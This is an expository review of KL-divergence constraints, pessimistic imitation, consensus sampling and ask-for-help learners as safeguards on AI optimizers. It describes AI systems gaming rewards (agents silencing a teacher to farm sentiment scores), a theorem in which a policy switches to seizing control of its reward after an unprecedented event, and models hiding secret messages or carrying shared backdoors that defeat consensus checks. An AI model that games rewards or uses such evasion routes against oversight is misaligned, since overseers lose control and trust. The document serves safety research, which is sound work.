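Let π₀ be the base policy, π the new policy, R the reward for an output, and β the price of one nat of divergence. Training then tries to maximize

E[R] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The best policy has a simple form. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability π(y) of each output y to zero gives R(y) − β·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for π(y) gives

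π(y) = π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is again a normalizing constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this derivation and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, lowering β toward zero turns the formula into conditioning on success.

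Suppose an imitator of the travel agency's employee falsifies the accounts in one month out of a million. A month with fraud earns a reward of 1, and any other month earns 0.5. With β = 0.05, the best policy commits fraud in about 2 percent of months. With β = 0.03, it does so in about 95 percent. Choosing safely between these two values requires knowing how often the imitator commits fraud.

An alternative is to set a fixed limit on KL divergence from the imitator, the *KL budget*, and maximize the policy's reward within it. If the imitator would commit the fraud with probability one in a million, making the fraud certain uses ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of the budget.

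It is hard to tell how widely developers still use such penalties in 2026. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base policy, and they repeated the claim in the abstract of the 2025 conference version. *On-Policy Self-Distillation*, from June 2026, still treats the penalized objective as standard, which shows that researchers still study it but is weak evidence about how the largest developers train their models.

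Some reinforcement learning methods limit changes to the policy without keeping it close to the original imitator. An undated forum post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, reviews the main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, limits each update by clipping the ratio between the new policy and the one just before it, but many small updates can still carry the policy far from the imitator. GRPO, a 2024 method, uses the same clipping and adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model. If a developer keeps the clipping but drops the penalty, the training no longer ties the policy to the imitator.

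### Two small divergences and an infinite one

The penalty keeps KL(π‖imitator) small, and training the imitator keeps KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so π and the demonstrator can be far apart even when both are close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example.

If the demonstrator always chooses tails, while the imitator and the new policy π each choose heads with probability ε/2 for some ε between 0 and 1, then KL(π‖imitator) is zero and KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π‖demonstrator) is infinite, because π sometimes chooses heads and the demonstrator never does.

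With ε = 0.01, the imitator chooses heads one time in 200, and the demonstrator's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. The new policy in this example has not been optimized. If heads earned a reward, a divergence budget of ln 200, about 5.3 nats, would let the policy choose heads every time.

### A switch after an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that a policy can depart much further from the imitator and still count as close to it. The theorem concerns one long run in which trusted people choose the first k actions and a learned policy chooses the rest. The imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all programs that predict the next item in a sequence, and each program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. This is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. For any object x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program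 that computes x.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize a utility function U, which assigns each m-step history a number between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues assume that U differs from what its designers want and that coming close to the maximum is therefore dangerous. Their example is an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

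An event E is *unprecedented* until the first time it happens. Suppose E first happens at step t, and pick any value v below the best that a policy could achieve from there, judged by the mixture's own predictions about the world. Then there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the run, whatever the observations, is at most

Δ·ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

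Here ξ is the probability that the mixture gives to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the last inequality in its proof gives the tighter bound.) Δ has no term for the demonstrator's policy, so the bound is the same whether she would sometimes seize control or would never consider it.

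For any hypothesis ν in the class, the proof constructs a second program, ν′, that does what ν does until E happens, then searches for a policy with value above v and follows it. Besides the code for ν, ν′ needs descriptions of E and U, a target that determines when the search stops, and some code to join the pieces. These add at most Δ bits, so the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

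Every hypothesis ν has a modified copy ν′ that makes identical predictions until E happens, so data seen before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E first happens, the copies therefore have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total posterior weight, and from then on they all predict the same reward-seeking policy. The imitator thus gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's never exceeds Δ·ln 2, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

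The copies are treacherous hypotheses, but they can matter here with far less weight than in the dispute between Cohen and Christiano. In that dispute, the number of queries depended on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses had relative to the truth. In this setting they can have 2³⁰⁰ times less weight than the truth and still matter, because the optimizer searches for them.

If Δ were 300 bits, the switch would add at most 208 nats of KL divergence. Over the agency's 32,768 steps, this is about 0.006 nats per step, which would look like close imitation. A smaller limit on the divergence does not rule out the switch, since the policy can make it in only some runs. KL divergence is convex, so switching with probability p adds at most p times 208 nats, and a limit of 20 nats allows a switch in nearly 10 percent of runs. A cap on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the imitator's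 would be much stricter. If the imitator gave the switch a probability of 2^(−300) and no event could become more than a million times as likely, the switch would have a probability below 10^(−84).

Divergence adds up step by step, so a policy that only imitates at first uses none of its allowed divergence. If pursuing U is not urgent, the policy can also keep imitating until a simple unprecedented event occurs, then switch to pursuing U.

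Cohen and colleagues showed that total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL divergence. Under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected utility, even if the base policy is the demonstrator herself. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same total variation whichever action receives it, so the best policy moves it all to the highest-scoring actions. A cap on KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

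### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of trusted actions, k, does not appear in the bound. More data makes the imitator more accurate, but it leaves the weight ratio between each hypothesis and its copy unchanged until E happens. More data can affect the bound only by including more simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to a person for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to them for the first time in their second month of life.

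They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the history has reached length T", which happens once and takes about K(T) bits to describe. However long the history already is, some larger number has a short description. For example, 10^(10^10) takes seconds to write down but is far more steps than an agent could take.

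The proposition does not limit the wait for such an event, and one too far away is no use to an agent with a limited lifetime. But the wait need not be long, because there is always a power of two between any number and its double. The first power of two above a million is 2²⁰, and the first above a trillion is 2⁴⁰. The exponents 20 and 40 take five and six binary digits, so with a million times more data, a nearby simple event is only about one bit more complex.

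The term K(v·ξ) is harder to assess, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The program must contain a target at which its search stops, set slightly below the product of the best achievable value and the probability of the history. If the observations carry n bits of information, this product is about 2^(−n), so describing it takes about log₂ n bits for its size and a few more for precision. That is roughly 20 bits for a million bits of observations and 40 for a trillion. On this estimate, a millionfold increase in experience raises the bound by about 21 bits, or 15 nats.

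Cohen and colleagues see the same pattern in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data. They conclude that a base policy meant to restrain an optimizer should not approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral trained only to predict text. In a conversation transcript, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A small model called DistilBERT rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

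The base policy was Mixtral too. The agent was a small network that adjusted Mixtral's probabilities for the next token, based on Mixtral's internal activations and the share of the episode left. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in industry practice, but it failed. The penalty became too small to matter once the agent found a strategy with high reward, and with a larger penalty the agent never started learning. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the episode and chose how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. The budget rose gradually from zero during the first three million of six million training steps.

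They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the 10-nat agents earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. The 10-nat results therefore cover only the three runs in which optimization succeeded.

The 20-nat agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then also said nothing, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges can still yield more total reward than warm ones because the agent receives a reward for every reply. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens and a warm one with the full reward of 1 took 40, five silent exchanges would fit in the same space and yield 2.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines to fit in more exchanges.

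Empty lines are unlikely from a teacher, so the first few used much of the agents' budget. After several of them, Mixtral itself predicts that the silence will continue, so later empty lines use almost none. The modified hypotheses in the proof follow the same pattern, with one penalty for the switch and little afterward. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to make the change in spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it to move in that direction, with moderate success.

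Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same, and trained for another three million steps. The average divergence per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

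They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the first agent in each comparison won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

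The more an agent had been optimized, the worse and simpler its teaching was. The intervals correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison, which is enough to make the direction clear, although the only judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, a fairly weak one.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents also moved far from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and it seems implausible to them that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student in distress. They did not measure this. Text from the web also contains blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so some of the silence might be an accurate prediction of the data.

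By their own account, the experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. The theory has four steps:

- A Bayesian imitator must give real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it cannot rule them out.
- An optimizer can exploit this probability.
- Policies that nearly maximize reward are simple, because a short program can search for them.
- The imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior in new situations.

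Silence probably does maximize the reward, but that is not why it is simple, so the experiment gives no evidence for the third step. Cohen and colleagues add that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to exhibit the failure in the theorem. They did observe that a model can make a lasting switch to simple, unhelpful behavior within a KL budget. They think this helps explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that true performance first rises and then falls as a model is optimized for an imperfect reward.

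### Holding the policy to the pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator from 2022 as the base policy, since it gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. They prove that, for any budget b, a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

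The proof takes one line. If the truth is in the top set, the lowest probability of each action is at most the demonstrator's own. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so at every step

ln(π / pessimistic imitator) ≥ ln(π / demonstrator).

Summing over the steps and averaging over what π does preserves the inequality, so KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) is at least KL(π‖demonstrator). If the demonstrator would never take some action, the pessimistic imitator gives it probability zero, and no finite KL budget lets π take it. The modified copies can no longer make an unlikely action likely, because a single plausible hypothesis that gives the action low probability is enough to keep it low. The guarantee fails only if the true hypothesis ever drops out of the top set, which has probability at most α/w.

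A KL bound gives only weak protection against actions that are merely rare. Even with a limit of 1 nat, an action that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the imitator can have a probability of nearly 6 percent under the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

The stricter limit has a drawback, because the pessimistic imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one. In the agency simulation at step 1,000, they sum to 10/27 for the client who always wants a star. Any policy that must choose an answer therefore diverges from the imitator by at least ln(27/10), or 0.99 nats, on that request. Copying the employee exactly would give a divergence of 1.06 nats. A policy limited to 20 nats in total would reach that limit after about 20 such requests, and its top set would never shrink because it never queries. If the plausible hypotheses have no action in common, every policy has infinite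 divergence.

Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, so its probabilities may also sum to less than one. Ideally, it should ask the demonstrator whenever it declines. Any run that stops unfinished gets zero utility, which encourages the optimizer to act when the budget allows.

They point to Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper as a reason to expect requests for help to become rarer, since the sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite. But that theorem covers runs in which the pessimistic imitator itself acts, and they do not extend it to an optimizer. An optimizer might decline more or less often than the imitator would query, and might steer into situations where the hypotheses disagree.

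The greater obstacle is computation. Ideal Bayesian imitation is also intractable, but ordinary language models approximate it in some sense because they are trained on the same objective. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic version. They suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all plausible kinds of hypothesis. They also reported no experiments on the proposal.

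### What the demonstrator could not do

Cohen and colleagues concede that holding a policy close to human behavior limits how far it can surpass people. They aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic, and do not claim to have a way to achieve anything better.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. The reader argued that a superhuman system needs a direct specification of good and bad outcomes, and that closeness to people cannot replace it. Another reader replied that reward has a similar limit, and that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate from past behavior to what would be normal there, although normal behavior need not be safe. The first reader answered that reward extends further, since a person can recognize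 a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have thought of some of the steps.

The objection is right about the ceiling, because a KL limit restricts improbable plans whether they are good or bad. If the demonstrator would find a cure with probability one in a million and commit an undetected fraud with the same probability, making either one certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. A limit loose enough to allow the cure therefore also allows the fraud, and only the reward can favor one over the other. The answer about chess and malaria assumes that the reward is higher for the right outcome, but Cohen and colleagues introduced the limit for cases where it is not.

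In the discussion, a reader also suggested applying the penalty at several scales. A strange transcript that incurs little penalty on each token might look very strange in summary, so a penalty on summaries could catch it. The reader noted that a penalty for diverging from the true demonstrator should already catch it. The data-processing inequality supports this, since the summaries of two policies can never diverge more than their full outputs do. A penalty on summaries can therefore help only if it uses a different imitator that predicts summaries better than the token-level model does.

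An answer to *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* describes the same weakness from a practical perspective. Its writer thinks that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still write long, fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. In terms of total divergence, this is plausible if the decisive sentence is short, because once that sentence has set the plan, the base policy predicts the rest of the text well and the rest adds little divergence, as with the empty replies.

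### Rare but enormous errors in the reward

Replacing the imitator with the demonstrator would remove the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe, but a KL penalty can still fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards of the form V + X, where V is what the designers care about and X is a certain kind of error.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, then for any target and any ε > 0 there is a policy whose average reward exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the base policy is below ε.

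The construction moves a small amount of probability, c/t, onto outcomes with a reward above t. If the average reward was near zero, this raises it by at least about c. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·ln(1/P(reward > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression goes to zero as t grows. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is t^(−3), and we want to raise the average by at least 100. With t equal to a million, the policy gets a reward above t one time in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.003 nats, even though such rewards have become 10¹⁴ times as likely. If the tail instead fell as e^(−t), raising the average by 100 would require a divergence of at least about 95 nats.

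If the high rewards come from the error X and the true utility V has light tails, the average reward can grow without limit while V stays no better than under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It can go unnoticed because the policy exploits the error rarely but on an enormous scale, so the reward is near zero in most runs.

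Capping the divergence at a fixed value may not help either. In an informal model by Kwa and colleagues, the agent can change the true quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Under a fixed cap, once the reward is large, the agent gains more by making exploits more extreme and letting quality fall than by improving its answers. They think V then probably ends up near the base policy's level.

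Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then lowering β toward zero makes the average of V grow without limit. They prove similar results for selection, which keeps only outcomes with a reward above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average of V among the selected outcomes returns to its original level if the error is heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the average grows without limit.

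These good outcomes can fail when the error is not independent of V, even if neither has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a bell curve and the error averages zero for every value of V, but varies only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest totals of V and error then come from large errors on mediocre outcomes, so selecting for them returns the average of V to its original value of zero.

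To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

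They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Choosing the best one 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, because Llama would almost never produce it, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Simple selection would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot exclude rare extreme rewards. Even if the rewards are light-tailed, the errors may be heavy-tailed or depend on V.

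The two papers describe different failures. Cohen and colleagues limit utility to values between 0 and 1, which excludes heavy tails, and the failure they describe occurs because the imitator cannot rule out what the demonstrator would never do. The failure Kwa and colleagues describe can occur even with a perfect base policy, because the reward is unbounded. The pessimistic imitator addresses only the first failure.

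Bounding the reward addresses the second, but can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed in reality. If the designers clip its rewards to a fixed interval, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

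## Abstaining and asking for help with models that can be run, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator for a realistic model class, because it needs the posterior weight of every hypothesis. It is much easier to run a few trained models, compare the probabilities they assign to an output, and withhold the output if those probabilities differ too much. Without a prior, though, something else has to fill the role that the true hypothesis plays in the top set.

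### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues wanted a generative model that learns from protected works but almost never copies them. For each work C they choose a reference model, safe_C, that had no access to C. A model p is *k-near access-free* on a prompt if, for every work C and every output y,

p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ·safe_C(y).

Summing over outputs gives a bounded-factor guarantee with c = 2ᵏ. A weaker version caps the KL divergence instead. The reference model stands in for the demonstrator and can differ for each work.

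Such a model can be built by splitting the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and training one model on each half. For any work, one of the two models was then trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, divided by Z, the sum of these minima over all outputs. The minimum is never more than either model's probability, so no output becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as under the model trained without the work. Z equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models.

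Suppose the first half of the data contains a poem, the second half contains a song, and only three outputs are possible.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum | Minimum divided by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poem | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.2005 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| The song | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.1505 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| An original verse | 0.599 | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.9967 |

The combined model copies the poem 0.33 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when picking one of the models at random. The minima add up to 0.601, so the combined model is 1.66 times as likely to copy the poem as model 2, which never saw it.

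If these two models were its only plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator would use the same minima and query with the remaining probability, 39.9 percent, which keeps the factor at or below 1 + θ, or 1.4. The method of Vyas and colleagues can't query anyone, so it scales the minima up, which gives a factor of 1/(1 − θ). The two factors are close when the models mostly agree, but as the disagreement θ approaches 1, the first never exceeds 2 while the second grows without limit.

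The method relies on how the data is split instead of assuming realizability. Neither model has to be accurate, but for each harm, at least one of them must not have learned it. If a work appears in up to m documents, the data must therefore be split into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks the work. If a close paraphrase of the poem ends up in the other half, both models may give the poem a probability of 0.4, and the minimum is then also 0.4.

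For long outputs, there are too many possible texts or images to add up the minima over all of them. Vyas and colleagues therefore also propose a sampler that draws from any model p until it can accept a draw. It accepts a draw only if the draw's probability under p is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of the two half-data models. If the sampler accepts a fraction ν of its draws, the exponent in the guarantee rises from k to k + log₂(1/ν).

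Vyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after adding enough copies of two extra images to make up about 2 percent of the training data. A model trained on everything reproduced both images. With k = 500, the sampler rejected 3.5 percent of the draws, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The guarantee only limits the factor to about 2⁵⁰¹, which would be useless for a one-in-a-billion event. But they estimate that a good model gives a typical image of this kind a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which keeps the probability of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The estimate does not cover near copies, which are far more numerous.

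They also trained two language models on separate parts of a large collection of web text and combined them by taking the minimum of their probabilities for each token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. The average cap was 0.228 bits per token, about 7 percent of the entropy of the next token, or 228 bits over 1,000 tokens. A model without access to a passage of that length is so unlikely to reproduce it that copying remains very unlikely under the cap, but the cap doesn't rule out a single harmful sentence with a probability of one in a billion. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* notes that it gives no protection against a user who sends many.

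### Consensus sampling

Developers can keep a poem out of half their data, but they cannot do this for a harm nobody has identified. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of an image model that hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Some ways of hiding messages are provably undetectable to anyone who inspects only the picture. Comparing models' probabilities can still reveal the message, because the model that hid it assigns that exact picture a far higher probability than other models do.

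Consensus sampling takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe on the given prompt. This assumption replaces realizability, and nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. The sampler runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these, divided by the average of all k.

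If no round returns an output, the sampler abstains.

In any round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so the round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest. This is at most the average over any s models we care to choose, including the s safest. Summing over the outputs in a bad event B and over R rounds gives

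M(B) ≤ R × (the average probability of B under the s safest models).

This is a bounded-factor guarantee with c = R. If three of five models each cause a harm one time in a billion, then with s = 3 and R = 10 the sampler causes it at most one time in 100 million, whatever the other two models do. Kalai and colleagues also show that the other models can influence the result only by choosing among R draws from the safe models or by forcing an abstention. The worst case is best-of-R sampling in which an adversary scores the draws, so both have the same factor, R.

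The sampler abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is now the chance that a single round succeeds. With the two models in the poem example and s = 1, it abstains 39.9 percent of the time after one round and 6.4 percent after three. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least Δ/s, where Δ is the *overlap* of the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives the output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35 percent after 10 rounds and 0.5 percent after 50. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to make the sampler abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues prove that any other way of combining the models that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk.

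They tested the sampler with Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, on 30 prompts. Two sources drew ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. With s = 2, the sampler never returned one of these images, while choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time.

| Rounds, R | Abstentions observed | Abstentions the formula predicts |
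|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.3% |

Both safe sources were the same model, so they gave every image the same probability p, while the third source gave it essentially zero. The average of the two lowest probabilities is p/2, which makes Z one half. The observed rates fit the resulting predictions well for only 30 prompts. But because the safe sources were identical, the test doesn't measure how much two different safe models would overlap.

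Safe models may hardly overlap on long texts. Suppose two of them differ in a single habit. At each of 1,000 places in a text, one writes "big" instead of "large" 60 percent of the time and the other does so 40 percent of the time. Their overlap is then at most (2√0.24)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. With s = 1, a sampler would need hundreds of millions of rounds, and an R that large would remove most of the protection against a one-in-a-billion harm. Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation. They suggest, among other things, letting large models supply short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the output. They also suggest multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1, which makes the sampler abstain less but raises the bound on risk by the same factor.

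*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a version of the sampler that keeps the rejected outputs. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of them half the time. This roughly halves the abstention rate, but the bound no longer holds. With R = 1 in the image test, the sampler would draw an image with a hidden number a third of the time, almost always reject it, and then return it half the time, so about one run in six would return such an image.

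Shared flaws are a problem for every version, because the bound is relative to the s safest models. In a panel of five with s = 3, an attacker gains little by planting a backdoor in two models. If a third has the same backdoor and causes the harm half the time, the average over the three safest is at least 1/6, so for R of 6 or more the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

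Repeated use also weakens the protection. Each call can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, so with R = 10 an attacker would need at least 20 calls to extract the 67 bits of a card number.

### Panels that vote on answers

Overlap is much less of a problem when the possible answers are short. Several models answering a math question can agree on the number even if they would word the solution differently. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put four language models from different families on a panel that can abstain when its members disagree. The table shows the results, in percentages, on four sets of math problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to competitions (OlympiadBench and AIME).

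| Problems | Accuracy with no abstention | Unanimity: abstains | Unanimity: accuracy | Three of four: abstains | Three of four: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 6.5 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 15.0 | 99.5 | 5.8 | 98.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 46.6 | 92.5 | 28.2 | 88.8 |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |

Requiring unanimity removes most of the errors on three of the four sets, but on the hard problems it also removes at least about half of the answers. The perfect score on AIME is weak evidence because the panel was unanimous on only 10 of the year's 30 problems. Getting all ten right is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

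The same panel did much worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. When all four models agreed, they were right only 76.9 percent of the time on GPQA and 70.2 percent on MMLU-Pro. Independent mistakes cannot explain accuracy this low. Suppose four models each get a four-option question right 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick a wrong option at random. They would agree on the right answer in 13 percent of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.1 percent, so their unanimous answers would be 99 percent accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the plateau to errors that the models share, which abstaining on disagreement cannot catch.

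These panels assume that when most of the models are wrong, at least one will disagree with them. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues supports this assumption for the pessimistic imitator, because the true hypothesis probably stays in the top set. No comparable result holds for four models that learned from much the same text, and their agreement may depend more on that text than on the truth.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found an even weaker signal when several models discuss a medical question over multiple rounds until they converge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the amount of final agreement scored 0.512 at separating right conclusions from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on how the agreement formed scored 0.696.

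Showing the panel evidence against its conclusion also helped to identify errors. The panel flipped 14.0 to 26.5 percent of its wrong conclusions and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of its correct ones. But at least 73 percent of the wrong conclusions did not flip, so a system that abstained only after a flip would still give most of its wrong answers. The paper's abstention rule, ProbeGuard, has a guarantee on the error rate among the questions it answers. The guarantee holds on average, and guarantees of this type generally require new questions to resemble the ones used to set the rule.

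### Asking for help without a prior

A panel learns nothing by abstaining, but the learner that Plaut and colleagues designed asks a mentor for help and uses the answers to ask less often later. The goal is for the learner to survive a run of T steps about as often as the mentor would.

If the learner reuses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the local generalization assumption limits the loss of safety to L times the distance between the two situations. The follow-up paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption holds only when the system represents these two sizes as far apart.

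The impossibility proof shows why this assumption is not enough. Suppose that a situation is a random number between 0 and 1, that there are two actions, and that L is 1. The interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and in each one an action chosen at random is perfectly safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A learner that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps knows nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it chooses wrongly in them about half the time. The mentor is certain to survive, but the learner makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 80,000.

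To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class for which one of two conditions holds:

- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The situations can then be arbitrary.
- The class has finite VC dimension and the situations are *smooth*. This means that no set of situations is ever more than a fixed factor more likely than under a uniform distribution.

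They therefore still assume realizability for the mentor, but they need no prior and no model of the world. The smoothness condition is also a bounded-factor condition, applied to the environment instead of the imitator.

The learner keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and uses them to choose a tentative action. It then looks for an earlier query in which the mentor took that action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. If there is none, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, though it still asks at random times to update the weights. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and the distance test limits the loss from each to L·ε.

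Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner version of these rates in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If a single number describes each situation, ε is 1/√T, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/4), and their total loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would involve about 32 mistakes with a loss of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.03, and queries on 3 percent of steps. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the corresponding formulas give a total loss of 0.53 and queries on 53 percent of steps. Plaut and colleagues call the rates barely sublinear in this case.

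The follow-up also extends the result from survival to reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects. In its example, a learner chooses between two unlabeled doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell them apart without help. Under some earlier definitions of success, a learner that took the bad door could still succeed, because it was judged only on whether it did as well as possible from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the learner in the same state, let each run separately, and compare their total rewards. They prove that the learner's average shortfall per step goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

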